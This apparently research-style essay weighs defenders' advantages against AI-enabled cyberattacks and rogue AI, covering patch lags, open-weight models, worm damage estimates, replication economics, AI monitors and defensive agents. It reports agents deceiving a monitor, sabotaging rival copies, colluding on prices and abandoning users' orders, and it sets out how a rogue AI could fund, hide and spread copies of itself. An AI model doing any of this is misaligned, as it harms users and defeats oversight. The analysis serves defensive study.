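The defenders' advantage now depends on the safeguards. In one Anthropic test of rediscovering known flaws, the widely available Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, slightly above the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 78.3%. An attacker who got around the safeguards could therefore use a model about as good as the one defenders had to apply for, without waiting for a competitor to match it.

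### How long a head start has to last

A head start protects a computer from an attack through a particular flaw if

time to find + time to check + time to fix + time to install < lead

where the lead is the time until attackers get an equally capable model. Take a flaw that defenders need a month to find and two months to check and report. If the maintainer writes a patch in two weeks and most users install it over the next three months, the process takes six and a half months. (Only the two weeks is a measured figure.) Writing the patch is a small part of the total, so speeding up that step alone would not help much.

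The two-week figure is also probably too low. Anthropic gave that average for serious flaws in May, when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average could not yet include flaws that take several months to fix.

Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by May 22. Even if all 629 patches made by November 2 were for those reports, maintainers had patched only 39% of them after more than five months. The real share could be higher if many fixes were unannounced or many reports were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company later removed many duplicates from its totals.

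Publishing a patch can make installing it more urgent, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a freely downloadable model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Slammer infected computers whose owners had not installed a patch released six months earlier. Owners who wait that long now are at much greater risk.

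### How far behind open-weight models are

The easiest way for attackers to get an equally capable model without safeguards is to download one. The latest estimate, from Epoch AI on October 16, 2026, puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. *How far behind are open models* finds a longer lag of eight to ten months across a range of skills, using private tests that developers can't train their models on.

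With a lag of six to seven months, attackers would have been able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. By then maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Organizations that joined in June had a lead two months shorter than the first partners had.

Attackers may have to wait longer for that model than these estimates, because the estimates measure how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's open ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time open models need to reach the current best, which is harder to forecast. Mythos Preview was such a large jump that open models could take more than seven months to match it. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

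The lag also differs by skill. In August the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its new open-weight model, GLM-5.3, beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. It trailed both on a test of building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score on the first test. Still, defenders may have very little lead in finding flaws, even if they are several months ahead in exploiting them.

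Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to strengthen its safety controls and give selected security partners access first. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the company had planned to wait two weeks but published the weights after 11 days, on August 25. Those 11 days are shorter than the average time Anthropic reported for writing a single patch, which doesn't include the time to install it.

### What an export-control order could reach

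Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The order worked because people could use these models only through servers that Anthropic or its business partners controlled. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it.

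Four days after the withdrawal, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. A government can ban companies under its jurisdiction from hosting such a model, but it can't recall copies that people in other countries have already downloaded. AISI adds that people can run those copies where nobody can monitor them.

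Open weights can help defenders whom Anthropic has not chosen. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 because safeguards had stopped leading US models from helping. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, according to Baptista and Chen. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both sides have a point, but another tool for finding flaws does little for a hospital that can't install patches quickly.

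### GovAI's estimate of the risk from worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tried to estimate how much damage worms would do if advanced cyber skills became widely available. They focused on "elite exploits", which work against widely used software, give an attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on anything. Their model combines estimates of how many attackers could build such an exploit, how many of those attackers would release a destructive worm, and how much damage the worm would do.

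Suppose there are 1,000 moderately skilled hackers and AI enables a quarter of them to build an elite exploit. If each of those 250 has a one in 500 chance of releasing a worm in a given year, the expected number is 0.5 worms a year. At $10 billion per worm, about what NotPetya cost, the expected damage is $5 billion a year. The 1,000 and the one in 500 are invented, but the quarter comes from GovAI's scenario, in which each hacker works on the exploit full-time for three months. GovAI's own model gives an increase in expected damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, counting only the first major worm.

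GovAI also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). In the scenario, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

These estimates are for models released with open weights and no safeguards. GovAI asked what would change if vetted defenders got unrestricted access four months earlier. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and some thought the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. Respondents expected safeguards on closed models to stop mainly less skilled attackers.

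Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and Halstead and Righetti say their figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Respondents answered before Mythos Preview existed. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

### The long run and the transition

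Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's developers.) If a program contains a limited number of flaws that a given model can find, its owner can use the model to fix them all. An attacker with an equal model would then find none. Developers can also check new code before releasing it. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* imagines organizations eventually finding and repairing flaws in the software they use, without waiting for its maker, though it calls this speculation.

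This argument works only if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. There is a little evidence that they do. Garrity counted 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

Goldstein argues the opposite in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*. AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws, but people still fix them at human speed. Power plants and water systems often go years without updates because a change to one part might make others fail. Goldstein also expects rival companies to copy Mythos's abilities within months.

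Defenders could fall behind attackers at first and still win later, because fixing only some of a program's flaws may not keep an attacker out. Imagine 100 programs with ten serious flaws each, any one of which would let an attacker in. If defenders fix half of all the flaws at random, almost every program still has at least one. If they fix 95%, about 60 programs have none left, and if they fix 99%, about 90 do. Partial repairs still make an attacker search longer, but most of the protection comes once nearly all the flaws are fixed.

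Firefox may be approaching that stage, because Mozilla controls the code and can send updates to its users. Most of the open-source projects Anthropic scanned are probably much further from it. So many critical flaws became public in October 2026 that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reconsiders its author's earlier views on the danger of open models, but suggests that the strain on security teams may show that the system is working. A surge in disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws first. Whether they benefit depends on how many owners install the fixes before somebody uses those fixes to develop an attack.

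## Which advantages would hold against rogue AI

Early access helps people use AI to fix weaknesses. A more ambitious idea is to build AI systems solely to stop rogue ones. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, proposed this in 2019 in a public argument with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

### Defensive AI as police

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an exchange that began with an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, who argued that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. Russell replied that an AI can be dangerous without such a drive. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first, doing so is the best way to get the coffee.

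LeCun answered that designers would build safeguards into the robot's goals and correct the goals when problems appeared. If that failed, he said, people could attack the hardware that even a very intelligent machine depends on. He also predicted that a second machine built only to neutralize the first would always win if the two had about the same computing power, because he thought specialized machines outperform general-purpose ones. He compared these defensive machines to police rather than soldiers because they would have jurisdiction only over AI systems.

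Zador made a similar proposal for "protector robots", which Russell called terrifying. Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors would have weapons and could have the wrong goals too. LeCun also suggested that equally powerful AI could set the goals of other AI. Bengio replied that AI systems trained to judge other systems tend to be biased, and he worried that mistakes by very powerful systems would leave society little time to react.

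LeCun's claim about specialization now looks too strong, because Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, was among the best tools for finding software flaws in 2026. But the idea of AI police doesn't depend on that claim, and AI companies already use AI to monitor their agents. One of OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, while one of Anthropic's accepted an agent's false claim to be in a simulation.

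### Byrnes's counterargument

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. His first reason is that attack may be easier than defense. If defenders protect 1,000 systems, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, an attacker who attacks them all still has a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

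*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that the owners of a defensive AI are liable for what it does, so it has to obey the law, while a rogue AI can hack, steal and blackmail. An AI working for a private security company might have no right to act outside its clients' servers. An AI police force could act only after someone broke a law, and only in its own country. If a rogue system's owner didn't believe it was dangerous, defenders might have to wait for a court to rule.

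Giving defensive AI more power could remove some of these delays, but Byrnes argues that people may not trust it enough to do that. Requiring it to ask permission before every action may make it too slow, but without that requirement it could become the next threat. He also argues that defenders have limited resources and may need to prevent bad AGIs from being built at all. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He sees only extreme options left, such as forcibly stopping everyone from building AGI or relying on a friendly AGI that people can't correct, and he considers them unlikely to happen.

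Because defenders obey the law, they can also openly raise money, hire people, ask the authorities for help and expect the public to believe them. Whether those advantages are enough depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a hypothetical rogue AI that persuades someone to copy it to a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction. If one such success let it take over, good defenses everywhere else would be useless. But defenders can lose many times and still contain the attackers if a typical success means another stolen server.

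### How the conditions fared in the ten cases

The table shows whether defenders had each advantage. The entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Capability edge | Attackers adapt more slowly | Replication limit | Monopoly on force | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culiacán | Yes | Yes | Partly | No in 2019, yes in 2023 | Yes |
| Cosa Nostra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Once members talked |
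| Golden State Killer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | After 38 years |
| LockBit | Yes | No | Partly | Not in Russia | Yes |
| Contagious cancers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Late in dogs, rarely in devils |
| HIV | With three drugs | No | Partly | Partly | Late |
| Slammer and Conficker | Yes | Slammer yes, Conficker no | No | Partly | Yes |
| AI worms of 2026 | Untested | No | Partly | Untested | Untested |
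| Agents that overstepped in 2026 | Partly | Untested | Yes | Yes | After minutes to months |
| Early access to Mythos | For some months | No | No | Not over published weights | Not relevant |

HIV is rated "partly" for force because it kills some of the T cells that direct the immune response. It is also the clearest case of defenders succeeding without one of the conditions, since drugs contain the virus even though it changes much faster than they do. A missing condition therefore doesn't rule out containment if another can make up for it.

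### Capability edge

If a rogue AI is as intelligent as the defenders' AI, the defenders' lead would most likely have to come from computing power. The Kimwolf botnet's 2 million hijacked devices could do about as much AI work as 40 high-end GPUs. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis opened in 2024 with 100,000 high-end GPUs. If its owner used 1% of those for defense, they would provide 25 times as much computing power as the botnet.

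In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticizes the AI 2027 takeover scenario for letting the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same. In practice, other people would be using AI to improve their defenses during the same period.

More computing power doesn't guarantee that defenders find a flaw first. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two searches of 15 open-source projects by Mythos Preview. In one, agents working separately on assigned pieces of code found a total of 21 flaws. In the other, 45 agents that could talk to each other used about four times as much computing and found 266. Only 12 flaws turned up in both. If defenders had run the larger search and attackers the smaller one, the attackers would still have found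 nine flaws that the defenders missed. The two groups of agents looked in partly different places, so a more systematic defender might do better.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and more GPUs would not have made hospitals or power plants install the patches. The defenders' lead in computing power is probably large and durable, but how much protection it gives depends on how much of the repair work AI can do without waiting for people, and how much people will let it do.

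### Adaptation speed

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behavior they inherit, and those with better behavior multiply faster. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In what the paper calls agent-directed evolution, individuals also create variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

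Their model has two possible behaviors, and in each generation only one of them works. Suppose rogue copies can break in by method A or method B. After a change in the defenses, A works in 90% of generations and B in the other 10%. The population grows fastest in the long run if 90% of copies use A and 10% use B, so that some survive whichever method fails. If a share *f* uses A, and A works with probability *p*, the growth lost per generation is

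loss = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

With *p* = 0.9 and copies still split evenly, the loss is 0.37, which makes each generation about 31% smaller than it could have been. Once 80% of copies use A, the loss is below 0.04. Adapting means reducing this loss, and most of the benefit comes well before the behavior is perfect.

Blind selection can take a long time to adapt a population if the right behavior is rare. If one copy in a million has it and those copies multiply twice as fast as the others, they need about 20 generations to become half the population. A copy that can work out what changed and pass on the answer doesn't have to wait for the rare copies to multiply. Lo and Zhao prove that if learning is effective enough, self-directed redesign adapts fastest, followed by inherited learning and then blind selection. An AI could also borrow improvements. Stuff reports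 a suggestion that a language model could predict what it needs to survive and then find and add the code, much as bacteria pick up genes from one another.

A simple calculation shows what this does to containment. Suppose attackers change their methods every *A* days and defenders need *D* days to catch up with each change. If defenders can remove nobody until they catch up, they are effective for only this share of the time:

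1 − D / A

Suppose, using invented numbers, that defenders remove 25% of attackers a day when their methods work, and that each attacker produces 0.20 new ones a day. Against a gang that changes its methods every 180 days, defenders who need 30 days to adapt are effective 83% of the time. They remove an average of 21% of attackers a day, just enough to outpace the 20% growth. Against an AI that changes its methods every two days, the same defenders would never catch up. To win, they would have to adapt within about ten hours. Automated monitoring might be that fast, but a maintainer who takes two weeks to write a patch is not.

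Fast redesign can also go wrong. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent that judges its variants by the wrong standard reaches the wrong behavior sooner when it tests more of them. A rogue AI that practiced against a poor imitation of the real defenses would have this problem, and defenders can make it worse by not revealing which signal gave a copy away. Real losses would eventually correct the error, but that could take a long time. Testing more variants also has limited benefits, since even in the model's most favorable case, going from a thousand variants to a million only about doubles the gain in speed.

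An AI can change its code, its name and its methods of attack, but it still needs chips and electricity. A defense aimed at those needs would last longer than one aimed at a particular method. Similarly, HIV has trouble escaping antibodies that bind to parts of its coat it can't easily change.

### Natural selection among AIs

So far we have assumed that the rogue AI wants to avoid defenders. Selection could also make rogue AIs harder to find without any such intention, because copies that happen to be well hidden last longer. In a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued more broadly that competition between AI systems could favor traits that harm people.

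Whether that happens depends partly on who does the selecting. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will at first decide which AI systems get computing power, and therefore which lineages grow, much as dog breeders do with dogs. The biologist Viktor Müller and two colleagues contrast this "breeder" setting with an "ecosystem" setting, in which AI systems copy themselves and compete without anyone choosing between them.

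The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but he thinks Müller's team exaggerated how close it is. He calls today's systems domesticated, not feral. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding can go wrong, because developers mostly judge a complex AI by its behavior, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible.

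Their evidence that the danger is near is weaker. They cite the Palisade experiment as a case of unauthorized self-copying, but the researchers had told the agents to copy themselves. Nobody has reported a population of AI agents evolving freely outside a laboratory. Boudry therefore seems right about the present, though his argument would not apply to agents that could already pay for or steal their own computing power.

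The proposals of Müller's team include restricting replication and changing selection pressures so that deceptive systems do worse, according to the summary in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem without measurable thresholds. One possible threshold, which they don't propose, is the share of an AI population's computing power that people could withdraw. If people can withdraw all of it, they still decide which copies survive, as breeders do.

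### Replication limit

METR analyzed rogue replication in 2024, treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. An earlier METR framework, which *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarizes, describes a basic cycle in which an AI makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, uses it to get more computing power, and runs more copies of itself on it.

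Researchers have since shown that the copying itself is becoming easy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites figures from Britain's AI Security Institute showing that measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, companies attached less importance to self-replication. Anthropic's safety policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

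Running the copies still costs money. The smaller models in the Palisade experiment need one GPU, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and the largest needs two better ones at $5 to $8 an hour in total. If copies pay their own way, the growth rate is roughly

b = (daily income − daily running cost) / cost of starting a new copy

If a copy pays $1.50 an hour for its GPU, or $36 a day, and earns $50 a day, it saves $14 a day. If a new copy needs a month's rent in advance, or $1,080, saving for it takes 77 days, and the population doubles about every 53 days. If income falls to $30 a day, the copies eventually run out of money. Growth itself could lower income, because more copies would compete for the same jobs or victims.

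A large theft would remove this limit for a while. The Binance hackers stole about $3.3 billion that the authorities had not frozen by early November. That would rent 250,000 GPUs for a year at $1.50 an hour each. A customer that large would probably attract attention, so the AI would have to split its orders among many false identities. It could also hijack GPUs if it found enough that were poorly protected.

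The next table compares how fast attackers multiplied with how long defenders took to respond. The last column shows how many times the attackers would have doubled in that time if nothing had slowed them.

| Case | Attackers double in | Defenders' response | Possible doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican cartels | About 17 years | 3 years between the two arrests of Guzmán | 0.2 |
| Cosa Nostra | Not measured | 19 months from Buscetta's first statements to the trial | Unknown |
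| Golden State Killer | Did not multiply | 38 years from the 1980 murder to the arrest | 0 |
| LockBit | Not measured | 22 months from opening the case to the takedown | Unknown |
| Contagious tumor in dogs | Not measured | 3 to 9 months | Unknown |
| HIV, early infection | 0.65 days | About 2 weeks for the first antibodies | 22 |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Under an hour | Up to 420 |
| Palisade's AI worm | 54 minutes | 10 days | 270 |
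| OpenAI's agent, September 2026 | No copying reported | 18 minutes to alert people | 0 |
| Early access to Mythos | Does not apply | 7 months to patch 12% of reported flaws | Does not apply |

Nobody was defending the machines in Palisade's experiment. The 10 days is the median time companies took to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. After 270 doublings, a single copy would become about as many copies as there are atoms in the observable universe, so the worm would run out of suitable machines long before then. Its final size therefore depends much less on its copying speed than on how many GPUs it can reach and keep.

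A rogue AI would also have to trade the number of its copies against their intelligence, because both require chips. With 1,000 GPUs, it might run 1,000 copies of a small model, or a few dozen of a much stronger one that needs many GPUs per copy. The small copies could spread to cheaper machines but would be easier to outwit. Better chips and more efficient models weaken this limit every year, though defenders benefit from them too.

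### Whether copies would trust each other

Distrust limited the Mafia because every new member could betray the others. It might also limit copies of one AI. In tests Anthropic published in August 2026, copies with the same weights attacked each other.

In each test, three copies of one model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work.

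Anthropic ran 120 tests per model. Most conflicts between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although some of these copies had locked the others out first. In several runs, Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' orders to honor the result.

These copies fought because they had incompatible orders, which rogue copies might not have. In Palisade's chain, each copy passed the original instructions on to the next. Copies pursuing the same outcome would have little reason to fight. But a goal such as "keep yourself running" gives each copy a different self to protect, so two copies could compete for a single GPU.

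There is also evidence that agents cooperate too readily. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices to the penny even when they didn't. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers a study in which agents helped each other rather than do as they were told, though one skeptic thought the models were "just doing weird things". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents shared ways to attack, and reports no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group. This also matters for LeCun's proposal, because AI police would have to act against other AI systems.

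Copies also tend to make the same choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a project the same name. If rogue copies are this similar, an offer that persuades one to inform on the others may persuade most. Defenders who had the weights could test thousands of offers on their own copies before approaching a rogue one, which prosecutors can't do with a mafioso.

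Defenders could also pose as members. In a third test, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Rogue copies could sign their messages, as Conficker's author did, but defenders who seized a copy might also get its signing key. Distrust would probably limit rogue AI less than it limited Cosa Nostra, unless the copies had conflicting goals or defenders infiltrated them.

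### Monopoly on force

Shutting down servers would still shrink a rogue AI that can copy itself, as long as it loses servers faster than it gains them. The AI would have no obvious way to take servers back from whoever controls the building. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that shutdowns would become ineffective once an AI could reliably copy itself, but this is true only of shutting down a single server. LeCun made a similar point about physical attack in 2019, and it holds up better today than his claim about specialized machines.

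States can use this advantage only on machines they can find and reach. Russia shelters LockBit's leader, and a government could shelter a rogue AI because it profited from the AI, hoped to use it against a rival or did not believe the warnings. Owners of hijacked TV boxes may never learn that their devices have been hijacked.

Even a small refuge can keep the problem going elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 copies run where defenders can't reach them, and each starts 0.20 new copies a day on machines that defenders can reach. There, defenders remove 25% of copies a day while each copy makes 0.20 new ones, so the population would shrink by 5% a day without help from the refuge. Instead it settles where arrivals balance that decline:

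N = (1,000 × 0.20) / (0.25 − 0.20) = 4,000

If defenders doubled their removal rate to 50% a day, the number of copies would fall to about 670. Defenders could contain the copies but not eliminate them. If the removal rate fell below 20% a day, their number would grow even without new arrivals.

Force works best against the most capable copies of a rogue AI, as long as those need large data centers. A data center draws a lot of electricity, has a known owner and can't move. Small models on household devices are much harder to find and shut down, but each can do less. This advantage would shrink if strong models could run on ordinary computers, or if a rogue AI gained human allies or weapons to defend its machines.

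### Recognition and digital white blood cells

Recognition may be the weakest of the five conditions, because a stolen copy can be identical to a legitimate one, and even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when rogue copies are rare. Recognition would work much better if nearly all legitimate agents carried credentials, and if websites and hosting companies checked them.

One proposal is to have defensive agents patrol computer networks like white blood cells, removing any rogue copies they find. This could solve the problem of speed, since an agent already on a machine could act without waiting for an investigator. Many small agents would also be harder to disable than one central system.

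But such agents lack the access that white blood cells have in the body. White blood cells can enter most tissues and inspect the protein fragments that nearly every cell displays. Computers, by contrast, belong to millions of owners in different countries, who have good reasons to keep strangers' programs out. In 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm from Windows computers and installed the missing patch. It entered without permission, and its traffic disrupted many of the networks it reached.

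Many owners grant this access by installing security software, but doing so creates its own risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A rogue AI that took control of a defensive agent with the same access could deliberately do more damage.

Courts can also grant access. In April 2021, the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States, in most cases before the owners knew about it. By then, the hackers had been breaking into servers around the world for months, and the warrant did not cover servers abroad.
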